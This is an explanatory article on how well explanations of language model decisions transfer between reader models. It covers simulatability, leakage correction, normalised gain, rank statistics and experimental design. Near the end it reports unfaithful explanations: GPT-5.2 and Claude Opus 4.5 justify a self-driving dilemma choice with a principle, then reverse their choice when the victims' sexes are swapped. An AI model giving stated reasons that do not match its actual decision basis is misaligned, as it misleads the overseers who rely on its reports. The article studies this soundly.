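# Transfer of explanation quality across different reader models

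## What does it mean for an explanation to help a reader model?

Transfer of explanation quality is the degree to which an explanation that helps one AI model also helps others. Most of these explanations are texts that describe how a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached an answer or decision. The model writes the text itself, or another model writes it. Researchers used to test such texts on people, but this is slow and expensive, so they increasingly give the texts to a second language model and measure how much better it does with the explanation than without. The result depends on both the text and the model that reads it, so a different model might benefit more from the same text or not benefit at all.

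Suppose a bank uses a language model to judge loan applications. The model turns down an applicant and writes that her income is too low for the sum she asked for. The *target model* is the model whose behaviour people want to understand, and the *source model* is the model that writes the explanation. Here, as is often the case, one model is both, but the bank could also ask a different model to explain the refusal. The *reader* is the model that receives the explanation and has to use it, such as one that a regulator runs to check the bank's decisions. Papers also call the reader a predictor, simulator, judge, student or receiver.

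### Predicting the model or solving the problem

The regulator's model might have to predict what the loan model will do with a related application, such as one from the same woman with a higher salary, or it might have to judge whether she should get the loan. An explanation can help with one of these tasks and be useless for the other. If the loan model decides by postcode and its explanation says so, a reader can predict the next refusal very well but still have no idea who will repay. A sensible paragraph about debt and income might improve the reader's lending decisions without helping it predict the loan model, which still sorts people by postcode.

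Testing whether explanations help people predict an AI's output can miss differences in how well they help people make decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of plates of food, with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One group predicted the AI's verdict, while another saw its recommendation and made the judgement themselves. Both groups saw two types of explanation, either four similar plates of known fat content or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the prediction task, participants got 64% right with either type, and accuracy was also similar (40% and 41%) on the plates where the explanation was wrong. In the decision task, overall accuracy was again similar for the two types, but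 when the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the example plates and 48% with the ingredient lists.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the gap, since people who only have to decide can skip the explanation. A language model processes its whole prompt whatever the task, so the gap may well be a different size for model readers, though the tasks still differ for them.

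Studies of reader models test whether an explanation helps the reader predict a target model's behavior or solve a problem. In the second kind of study, the explanation is about the problem, and there is no target model to predict. For example, in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) take one model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer, and give it to other models facing the same problem. They record whether the other models reach the correct answer and, separately, whether they agree with one another. These measures can differ because a flawed chain of thought can lead several models to the same mistake. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "transfer utility" for a similar measure, which is whether a weaker model can use another model's reasoning to reach the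 right answer.

### Simulatability

The usual measure for the first job is *simulatability*, how well a reader can predict the target model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two tests of it, both taken from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader gets an input, the target's output and an explanation of that output, and predicts the target's output for a changed version of the input. The loan example with the higher salary is a counterfactual test.

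Forward simulation can be trivial because many explanations more or less contain the output. Hase and Bansal therefore tested readers on cases that had not been explained, and compared each reader's accuracy with their accuracy before seeing any explanations. They also balanced the test cases between ones the target model got right and ones it got wrong. Without this balance, a reader could score well by working out the correct answer and predicting that the target would give it. Their readers were students, but balancing matters at least as much for language models, because a strong reader that solves the problem itself will often predict a strong target correctly even if the explanation doesn't help.

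In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) extended the counterfactual test to free-form explanations by language models. In their opening example, they asked GPT-4, "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Anyone who reads this will expect GPT-4 to answer yes again when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, but it answered no. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, and it would help a reader learn about food in Morocco. For predicting GPT-4's answers, though, it was worse than no explanation, because it led to a confident wrong prediction.

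Chen and colleagues scored explanations by *precision*, which is how often the target gives the answer an explanation implies, counting only the changed questions to which it implies one. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it wrote them before answering and 84% when it wrote them afterwards. Human ratings of how plausible an explanation sounded had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01, compared with 0.39 between raters). So a reader finding an explanation convincing is poor evidence that it can now predict the target's answers.

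However, precision doesn't show how much the explanation helped. A reader who is right 80% of the time with the explanation might have been right 78% of the time without it. Later work mostly reports the *gain*, which is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest possible gain to get the normalised gain.

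*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete example of the test. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misstated the range of numbers that a small function could return. The proposed explanation was that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the error. If so, neutral names should remove it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after they were changed to "a" and "b". A reader with a good explanation should be able to predict this result. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to Gemma can make the edit and see what happens, so the prediction has little use except as a test of the explanation.

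### Leakage

If the loan model's explanation begins "I refused this application because", any reader can predict the refusal without learning how the model reached it. This is called *leakage*, because the explanation gives away the answer.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, worked out a correction. They trained a reader, a small language model called T5, to predict a target's answers from the question alone, from the explanation alone, or from both. When the reader gets the answer right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. They then compute the gain separately for the leaking and the non-leaking cases and take the plain average of the two:

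LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Weighting the two groups equally keeps the larger one, which is nearly always the leaking group, from dominating the average. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time in one of their two datasets and 97% in the other, so they adjust for leakage instead of discarding leaking explanations. A leaking explanation can still be informative. One of their examples asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. The explanation, that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, nearly names the option "exhaustion", but it also gives the reason for that answer.

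The correction changes the results considerably. On a task where the target model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the T5 reader predicted the target's answer correctly 98% of the time with human explanations, yet the adjusted score was only 4.3 points. With one model's explanations, it was right 94% of the time, but the adjusted score was −15.8. These explanations tended to mislead the reader when they did not give the answer away.

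Whether an explanation leaks the answer also depends on the reader. Three of the paper's authors acted as readers for 600 cases and disagreed with T5 about leakage in 132 of them. In 87 of those, the humans could work out the answer from the explanation but T5 could not. A stronger reader model would presumably have agreed with the humans more often, which would have changed the adjusted scores.

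Counterfactual tests avoid much of this problem because the explanation gives away the answer to a different question. The problem remains in studies where the reader answers the same question as the explanation. Pal and colleagues have a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer before they pass a chain of thought on. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, instead cut the text off at successive points to see when the reader starts to get the answer right. On competition mathematics, models that had to answer at once rarely succeeded before the text had stated the result, while models that could go on reasoning from the partial text usually did.

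### Why help is relative to the reader

A text can be informative to one reader and useless to another, but classical information theory does not capture this difference. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in code. By the classical measure, the messages contain the enemy's plans in full, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them. For everybody else they contain almost no information. The paper proposes an alternative, *predictive V-information*, where V is the set of prediction methods that a given observer can use. The information in a text is how much it improves the best prediction the observer can make with those methods. By this measure, deciphering a message creates information, which the classical theory rules out, and a good explanation can do something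 similar by spelling out what the reader could not have worked out alone. The value of an explanation therefore depends on the reader. "She owes too much relative to her income" is useful to a model that can compute the ratio from the application form, useless to one that cannot, and redundant for one that had already guessed the rule. The theory also assumes that an observer can ignore the text when ignoring it is better, so the average value never falls below zero, although the value for a single case can, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. Real language models are not guaranteed to ignore unhelpful text, so an explanation can make their predictions worse on average.

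### What changes when an explanation "transfers"

With three roles there are three things to swap, and papers use the word "transfer" for all of them.

Mayne and colleagues test for self-knowledge, that is, whether a model can say something about itself that an outsider could not. They replace a model's explanation of its own answer with one by a model that gave the same answer but belongs to a different family (a developer's line of related models), and ask readers to predict the first model as before. The normalised gain falls from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 family. The drop is consistent across families but small, so an outsider can provide most of what helps the readers.

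In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether one model's explanation also helps a reader predict other models. They gave the reader, GPT-5-mini, the chain of thought that Llama-3-8B had written while answering a question about a passage, and had it predict Llama's answer to another question about the same passage. The chain of thought raised the share of exact matches by 24.0 percentage points. When the reader used the same chain of thought to predict two other models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points. So most of the gain came from information about the passage and the task, and a smaller part came from information about Llama.

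The same study also tested a different reader as a robustness check. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, with the text and target unchanged, the gain from Llama's chains of thought was 17.9 points, about six points less than with GPT-5-mini. The earlier drop of about six points occurred when the text was less relevant to the models the reader had to predict. Here the text was just as relevant as before, but the new reader got less out of it, perhaps because it understood less or because it needed less help to begin with. The ranking of explanation types stayed much the same, with chains of thought first and quoted sentences from the passage second.

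From here on, transfer means a change of reader. Transfer matters because published scores come from very few readers. Hase and colleagues' main results rest on T5, and Hong and Roth's on GPT-5-mini. Karvonen and colleagues use one reader for their main results and repeat the test with models from two other companies. Mayne and colleagues average over five readers to avoid depending on any one, but they note that none of the five is among the strongest models, and that a stronger reader might extract more from an explanation or might already predict better without it. The first effect would raise the gain and the second would lower it, so nobody can work out a new reader's score from the old one.

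In use, these explanations will have different readers again, such as a regulator's model, next year's release, or a small model chosen because it is cheap. The scores may also become training targets. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could train models directly on the simulatability score that a model reader assigns, and Mayne and colleagues propose normalised gain as a training incentive. A developer who did either would shape explanations to suit one reader or a few, and would risk fitting those readers' quirks as well.

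## How is transfer between readers measured?

To measure transfer, researchers give the same explanations to several readers and compare how much each one improves. In the loan example, the regulator could have three models predict a set of the loan model's decisions twice, first without the bank's explanations and then with them. The results go in a table with a row for each explanation method and a column for each reader.

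Every reader has to get the same explanations, because new explanations for each reader would mix differences between texts with differences between readers. The conditions with and without explanations also have to match in everything else. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, small models that sort texts into classes such as professions or emotions. Some of their prompts contain examples of the classifier's predictions as well as explanations, so the baseline for these prompts has the same examples and no explanations. If the baseline left out the examples, the measured effect of the explanations would include whatever the reader learned from the examples.

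Including a row for an empty explanation in the results is a useful check. In one experiment, Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" and then tested an "explanation" that gave only the real name of each class. It scored higher than every genuine method they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. Leaked information of this kind would presumably help almost any reader, so a method that leaks it can appear to transfer very well.

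Some frameworks test each target model's explanations on only one reader. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) trains a reader with the same architecture as the target, so a BERT model predicts a BERT model and a BART model predicts a BART model (both are small, older language models). This allows comparison between types of explanation, but because the reader changes only when the target changes, the results cannot show whether another reader would benefit from the same explanations.

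When the reader has the same architecture as the target, an explanation can also score well just by listing the target's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) train "student" models to imitate a target and show them explanations only during training. They point out that a student could imitate the target perfectly by copying weights listed in an explanation, so they include students with other architectures, which cannot just copy them.

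### Gain and normalised gain

Each cell of the table holds a gain, either in percentage points or as a share of the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the reader predicts every answer correctly with the explanations, 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative value means they made its predictions worse. Physics teachers have used the same formula since 1998 to compare test scores before and after a course.

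Normalising matters because readers start from different accuracies. A reader that is right 60% of the time can gain up to 40 points, while one that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10. In raw points, almost any explanation would seem to transfer badly from weak readers to strong ones. The results of Pruthi and colleagues show that raw and normalised gains can rank readers differently. Their target was a BERT model that classified film reviews, and the explanations marked the words it attended to most. With 1,000 training examples, the explanations raised the accuracy of a small recurrent network from 78.2% to 81.1% and that of a BERT student from 91.5% to 93.9%. The recurrent network gained more points (2.9 against 2.4), but its normalised gain works out at 0.13, compared with 0.28 for the BERT student.

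Mayne and colleagues note that the normalised gain becomes noisy when a reader is already close to perfect, because the denominator is small. On a test of 200 questions, a reader with 60% accuracy makes 80 mistakes, and correcting one of them adds 0.0125 to its normalised gain. A reader with 95% accuracy makes 10 mistakes, so one correction adds 0.1. If accuracy instead drops by five points, the weaker reader scores −0.125 and the stronger one −1.

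Normalised gain, which divides the change by the room for improvement, does not make readers fully comparable either. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) compared it with Cohen's d, which divides the change by the spread of the scores, using data from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. They concluded that normalised gain favours groups that start with high scores. If the same holds for language models, strong readers will seem to benefit more than they do, which could hide a real loss of transfer. Publishing the two accuracies next to the normalised gain is safer.

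### A worked example

Suppose three readers, A, B and C, predict the loan model's decisions. A developer tuned method P on reader A by keeping the explanations that helped A most. Method Q uses no reader. The numbers are invented.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy with P | 80% | 72% | 81% |
| Accuracy with Q | 70% | 78% | 85% |
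| Gain from P (points) | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Gain from Q (points) | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Normalised gain from P | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Normalised gain from Q | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

For reader A, P closes half of the gap to perfect accuracy (20 of 40 points) and Q closes a quarter, so anyone who tested only A would choose P. For the held-out readers, P closes 2 of 30 points for one and 1 of 20 for the other, while Q still closes about a quarter of the gap. Q is therefore the better choice for any reader except A.

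Q has the same normalised gain for readers A and C, meaning that it corrects the same net share of their initial mistakes. Its raw gain falls from 10 points for A to 5 for C because C starts with half as many mistakes, so the raw figures alone could wrongly suggest poor transfer. P's raw gain falls from 20 points to 1, which is much more than the difference in starting accuracy can explain.

One way to condense the table is to divide the average normalised gain of the held-out readers by that of the training reader. For P this gives 0.058 / 0.50, or about 12%. This ratio is not an established metric, and it becomes meaningless when the training reader's gain is close to zero.

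Averaging across readers can hide the problem completely. P and Q both raise the three readers' average accuracy from 70% to 77.7%, so the normalised gain computed from these averages is 0.26 for both. Mayne and colleagues compute their main scores this way, from the average accuracies of five readers, although they also show each reader's results in an appendix. Pooling does less harm in their study because the explanations were not tuned on any of the five. Averaging the three normalised gains instead gives 0.21 for P and 0.26 for Q, which puts Q ahead but still hides how unevenly P works across readers.

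### Level transfer and rank transfer

The table can be used to check two kinds of transfer. *Level transfer* is whether, and by how much, the explanations help each reader. *Rank transfer* is whether the methods rank in the same order for each reader. Either can occur without the other. P raises the accuracy of all three readers, though only slightly for B and C, but the order of P and Q reverses between A and the others. Q could also rank above P for two readers even if both methods made their predictions worse.

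A regulator with one set of explanations and a new reader model needs level transfer, while a researcher who chooses between methods using a reader that takes little compute mainly needs rank transfer.

Normalising a gain, by dividing it by the room for improvement, cannot change the order of the methods within one column, because every method starts from the same unaided accuracy. It can change the order when the rows are different target models, because a reader finds some targets easier to predict than others. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations by Gemini 3 Pro raised the readers' accuracy by 8.1 points and those by Gemini 3 Flash by 7.8, but Flash had the higher normalised gain (30.8% to 28.4%) because the readers predicted it better without explanations.

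The usual measure of rank agreement between two readers is *Spearman's rank correlation*, written ρ. It is 1 when the two rankings are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods, d is the difference between the two ranks of a method, and Σ means adding up over all methods. With only two methods, ρ can only be 1 or −1, so a useful comparison needs more rows. Suppose the developer adds methods T and U, and the readers rank the four by gain as follows.

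| | P | Q | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank for reader A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank for reader B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rank for reader C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The differences in rank between A and B are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The same calculation gives −0.2 for A and C and 0.8 for B and C.

*Kendall's W* summarises the agreement of any number of readers in one figure between 0 and 1:

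W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of readers and n is again the number of methods. S measures how far apart the rank totals are. The totals differ widely when the readers agree, because one method gets all the low ranks and another all the high ones, and they are close together when the readers disagree. S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. In the example the average total is 7.5, the differences are 0.5, −3.5, −0.5 and 3.5, and S is 25. So W = (12 × 25) / (9 × 60) = 0.56.

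B and C agree closely with each other but less with A, the training reader, although the result looks like moderate agreement among all three. W does not distinguish the training reader from the held-out readers, so the correlation between the training reader and each held-out reader is worth reporting on a separate line.

W also overstates agreement when there are few readers. The average Spearman correlation over all pairs of readers equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.33 in the example. When rankings are unrelated, the average correlation is about zero and W is about 1/m, so three readers who rank at random will typically have a W of about 0.33. The W of 0.75 that Mayne and colleagues report for five readers corresponds to an average correlation of 0.69.

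Only the change that explanations cause in readers' predictions is evidence of transfer. Agreement between the readers is not, because readers that ignore the explanations and solve the task themselves can agree almost perfectly. Three of the readers that Poché and colleagues tested gave the same prediction about 85% of the time, yet the explanations changed their predictions very little.

### Reader-by-method interaction

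Some readers gain more than others from any explanation, and this is not overfitting. In the worked example, reader A gains more than B and C from P but about the same as they do from Q, so A is not simply better at using explanations. Statisticians call this pattern an *interaction*, because the effect of the method depends on the reader.

Radiologists have the same kind of table when they compare two types of scan and several doctors read every image. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe the standard model for it. Applied to explanations, it splits each gain into five parts:

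gain = overall average + method effect + reader effect + reader-by-method interaction + random error

A method that helps all readers has a large method effect, and a reader that benefits from every method has a large reader effect. The interaction is the variation that remains, apart from random error. In a small table, subtracting one row from the other shows it. P's normalised gain minus Q's is 0.25 for reader A and −0.20 for both B and C. Without an interaction, the difference would be the same for all three.

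The choice of scale can also create an apparent interaction. A method with a normalised gain of 0.5 for every reader would beat Q by 10 raw points for reader A, 7 for B and 5 for C. This looks like an interaction, but the method's advantage in normalised gain is nearly constant (0.25, 0.23 and 0.25). A reversal such as the one between P and Q is stronger evidence of an interaction because it appears on both scales.

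In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, the same explanations may have helped one student model and hurt another. The explanations came from DeepLIFT, a method that scores how much each word contributed to the target's answer. With one way of training on 4,000 examples, they raised BERT-large's accuracy from 93.7% to 94.8% but lowered the smaller BERT-base's from 93.6% to 92.0%. Differences this small may be due to chance. Even a clear interaction does not prove overfitting, since a held-out reader might, for instance, be too weak to follow the text.

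### Choosing held-out readers

A reader is held out only if the developer did not use its results to produce or choose the explanations. If the developer compares ten versions of P on reader B and keeps the best, B counts as a training reader, even though nobody trained anything on it.

Held-out readers can differ from the training reader in size, family and training. Using a larger model from the same family tests the effect of size. Using a model of similar size from another developer tests the effect of family, and using a version of the same model with different final training tests the effect of training. If the only held-out reader differs in all three, a drop in the gain could come from any of them.

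Testing only near-copies of the training reader can greatly overestimate how well explanation quality transfers to other readers. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement between readers' rankings of explanation methods with Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs that two readers rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average τ was 0.95 among five students that shared an architecture and differed only in settings such as layer size and learning rate. Among students with different architectures, it was 0.65 with one way of learning from the explanations and 0.47 with another.

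How a reader uses an explanation can matter as much as which model the reader is. When Pruthi and colleagues kept the student the same and changed only how it learned, τ was 0.64, about as low as between different students. Hong and Roth compared a reader that sees the explanation in its prompt with a smaller student that learns from explanations during training. For explanations that list important words in a fixed template, gains in the two set-ups had a weak or even negative rank correlation. That comparison changed both the model and the procedure, so the result cannot be attributed to either one. A test of transfer between models should keep the prompt and procedure the same.

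A reader may also do better with text from models in its own family, which can distort the comparison. Mayne and colleagues noticed that the Gemma reader seemed to favour explanations by Gemma models, and they write that more readers without links to the target models would be ideal. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models manage people's emotions, doesn't involve explanations but shows a similar bias. It uses two models from different families as simulators to score the others, and each gives a higher score to its own model. Without those self-scored models, the two simulators' rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Leaving out same-family pairs is reasonable for a fair ranking, but a study of transfer should report them separately, because a text that works best within its own family shows limited transfer.

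Testing more readers also gives more chances to find an exception. Poché and colleagues found small gains from explanations in three of their four readers, but the opposite pattern in the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. That reader also agreed less with the target in general, so they suspect that its lower ability contributed. They recommend using several readers and reporting results for each.

Held-out readers also need room to improve. If a reader already predicts 98% of the answers correctly, an explanation can raise its accuracy by at most two percentage points. Poché and colleagues suggest including more of the target's mistakes in the test, much as Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases.

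### Paired comparisons and repeated runs

Every reader should answer the same questions with and without explanations, and the analysis should compare the answers question by question. Suppose the test in the worked example has 200 questions, and Q corrects 30 of reader A's wrong answers but makes 10 right ones wrong, for a gain of 10 points. A paired analysis gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 3.1 points. Analyzing the two conditions as if they used separate sets of questions gives 4.7 points, because differences in difficulty between questions are then included as noise.

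By the same calculation, if P corrects eight of reader C's answers and spoils six, the gain is 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.7 to 4.7, so P may help C a little or may do harm. Even if the gain is significant for A and not for C, showing that the two gains differ requires a direct test of the difference.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Across many benchmarks, prediction noise was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, so averaging several runs greatly reduces the total noise. On a set of 164 programming problems, with single runs and no pairing, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Pairing reduces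 this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs do not reduce data noise, but more questions do. The questions should also be independent. In counterfactual tests they often are not, because several changed questions may belong to the same explanation, and one unusually clear explanation then improves several answers at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for "clustered" standard errors, which treat questions that share an explanation as a unit.

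### Treating readers as a sample

More questions and more runs make the result for each reader more precise, but they cannot show what would happen with a different reader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much the choice of model mattered when three language models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the final score, and disagreements about particular responses added 17%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Adding more responses does not reduce the effect of strictness, so a large test with one judge can give a precise figure that another judge would not reproduce.

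Hillis and Schartz distinguish between analyses that treat readers as *fixed*, whose results apply to new cases judged by the same readers, and analyses that treat them as *random*, meaning a sample from a larger population. Treating readers as random extends the results to similar readers who took no part, but it requires more data. In their example, which compares two types of heart-vessel scan, a study with five radiologists needs 126 patients if the readers are fixed and 213 if they are random. With three random readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. They recommend at least four readers for any claim about readers in general.

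The worked example shows why two held-out readers are too few. Q's normalised gain exceeds P's by 0.20 for both B and C, so an interval based on the spread between these two values would have zero width, as if Q's advantage were certain to be 0.20 for every other reader. Reader A cannot be added as a third, because the developer tuned P on it.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat language models as a random sample. Messing treats the judge models as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately and usually do not want to generalise to a population of models. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which tests how well language models rate classroom teaching, includes the model as a random factor. For transfer, the choice depends on the claim. An analysis with fixed readers is enough to show that explanations help a given set of five readers, but if a regulator wants to know about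 next year's model, the same analysis would overstate the certainty of the answer.

Even with random readers, the interval is probably too narrow. Wang suggests that language models behave alike because their developers use similar data and methods, and models within one family have even more in common. If three of five held-out readers belong to the same family, the sample may provide little more information than three readers would.

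## Do explanations help different models predict the same system?

Explanations usually help, at least in the most direct test of the question. Mayne and colleagues gave five held-out reader models the explanations of 18 target models, and the explanations improved predictions in 89 of the 90 reader-target pairs. The size of the benefit varied a good deal, though, and some explanations misled every reader.

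### How the test worked

The targets were six Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, four Gemma 3 and two Gemini 3 models from Google, three GPT-5 models from OpenAI and three Claude 4.5 models from Anthropic. They answered questions with two possible answers, drawn from seven datasets. Three datasets were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer). The questions in three others were about whether an employee would soon leave, whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and whether a bank customer accepted a savings offer. The seventh contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups of people. For each answer, the target wrote an explanation and listed the factors that mattered most.

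The readers predicted the target's answers to related questions with and without the explanations, and always saw the original question and answer. Three of the readers (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B) have weights that anyone can download, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are closed. Four of the five readers were also targets, so in a few of the 90 pairs a model predicts its own answers.

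Researchers often make the related questions by editing the original, which can produce cases that do not exist. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method, it produced an executive on an entry-level salary and a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. They therefore paired each record with another real one from the same dataset. To find matches, they grouped numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and searched for records that differed from the original in at most two features. They also made sure each record's neighbours had a mix of true outcomes. The dilemmas have no fixed list of features, so for those they paired scenarios that had the same kinds of people in different numbers. They drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all.

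The question a reader predicts has to be close to the one explained, because a distant question tests what the reader knows about the target model's other beliefs. Suppose a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by saying that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader would also need to know what weight the model assigns to the bill, which the explanation doesn't give. Consistent with this, Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's explanations became less useful when the two questions were allowed to differ in more features.

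The average gain across the five readers ranged from 3.8 points for the smallest target, Qwen3-0.6B, to 10.8 points for Gemma 3 4B. The normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%. No explanation could have brought them to 100%, because the targets do not always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved 36%, while a reader that knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached 78%.

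### Results by reader

Mayne and colleagues also give the accuracies of each reader, from which the normalised gains in this table follow.

| Reader | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain (points) | Normalised gain | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 0.34 | 122,201 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 0.33 | 122,205 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 0.36 | 122,205 |
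| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 0.24 | 19,771 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 0.23 | 19,722 |

The closed readers gained less than half as many points of accuracy as the open readers. Much of that difference comes from the closed readers' higher starting accuracy, which left fewer mistakes to correct. The explanations corrected about a third of the open readers' mistakes and about a quarter of the closed readers'.

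However, the readers did not all answer the same items. Each open reader answered nearly all of the 126,000 combinations of target and question pair, while each closed reader answered less than a sixth. Other counts in the study suggest that the closed readers' rows cover only the three GPT-5 targets. Those targets wrote better explanations than most, with normalised gains of 33% to 35%, so the table probably overstates how much explanations help the closed readers. The averages over all 18 targets allow a rough correction. If they weight the five readers equally, the two closed readers gained about 4 points over the full set, a normalised gain of about 16%. The explanations would then still have helped the closed readers, but would have corrected about half as large a share of their mistakes as of the open readers' mistakes.

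A low normalised gain can also be due to the target. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models to follow their own stated rules. After training, a reader that had not seen the rules predicted the models' behaviour with 78.5% accuracy, up from 73.0%, which left less for the explanations to add.

All five readers predicted too often that the target would change its answer, and the explanations helped in part by reducing this error. On questions where the target kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17.2% to 11.8%. In every reader, this improvement is larger than the overall gain (18.4 points against 11.9 for Qwen3-32B). The explanations must therefore have helped less on questions where the target did change its answer, and they may have done harm there. Some of the benefit that carries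 over between readers may arise simply because a reader that sees a confident argument for an answer is more likely to predict that the target will keep it.

### Do the readers agree on whose explanations are best?

A regulator might also want to know which of several models explains itself best, and whether the answer depends on the choice of reader. As noted earlier, the five readers' rankings of the 18 targets by normalised gain have a Kendall's W of 0.75. When Mayne and colleagues averaged results within groups of readers and compared the groups' rankings, agreement rose to 0.86 for groups of two, 0.91 for three and 0.95 for four.

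Overlap between the groups inflates the last figure. With five readers, any two groups of four share three members, so their averages would be similar even if the readers disagreed completely. If all five ranked the targets at random, W would still be about 0.8 for groups of four, 0.6 for groups of three and 0.4 for groups of two. The result for groups of two is the strongest evidence of the three because it is furthest above its random baseline. The relevant figure for anyone who plans to use a single reader is 0.75.

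Most changes in rank occurred in the middle of the list, between targets with nearly equal scores. The weakest targets were easier to rank. The explanations of Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3 1B were among the least useful, and a set without such clearly weak targets would probably have produced less agreement.

Explanations from a reader model's own family did not consistently help it more than explanations from other families. The Gemma reader appeared to benefit more from its own family's explanations, but OpenAI's two readers did not, and Gemini 3 Flash benefited relatively little from explanations by the Gemini 3 models. Mayne and colleagues judged this from a chart and did not test it statistically.

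The only pair with a negative gain was GPT-5 mini reading Qwen3-0.6B's explanations. Qwen3-0.6B gives almost the same answer to every case in a dataset, so its stated reasons can have little to do with its answers. GPT-5 mini may have done worse because it relied on those reasons.

### Explanations that mislead every reader

The averages don't show that explanations made predictions worse on some datasets. On the self-driving dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models made the readers' predictions worse on average. For Gemma 3 12B, the normalised gain was −30%.

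Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five readers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranges from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B among the ten targets for which they report it. In one example, a car can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that a car should generally keep its course and not swerve into people. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

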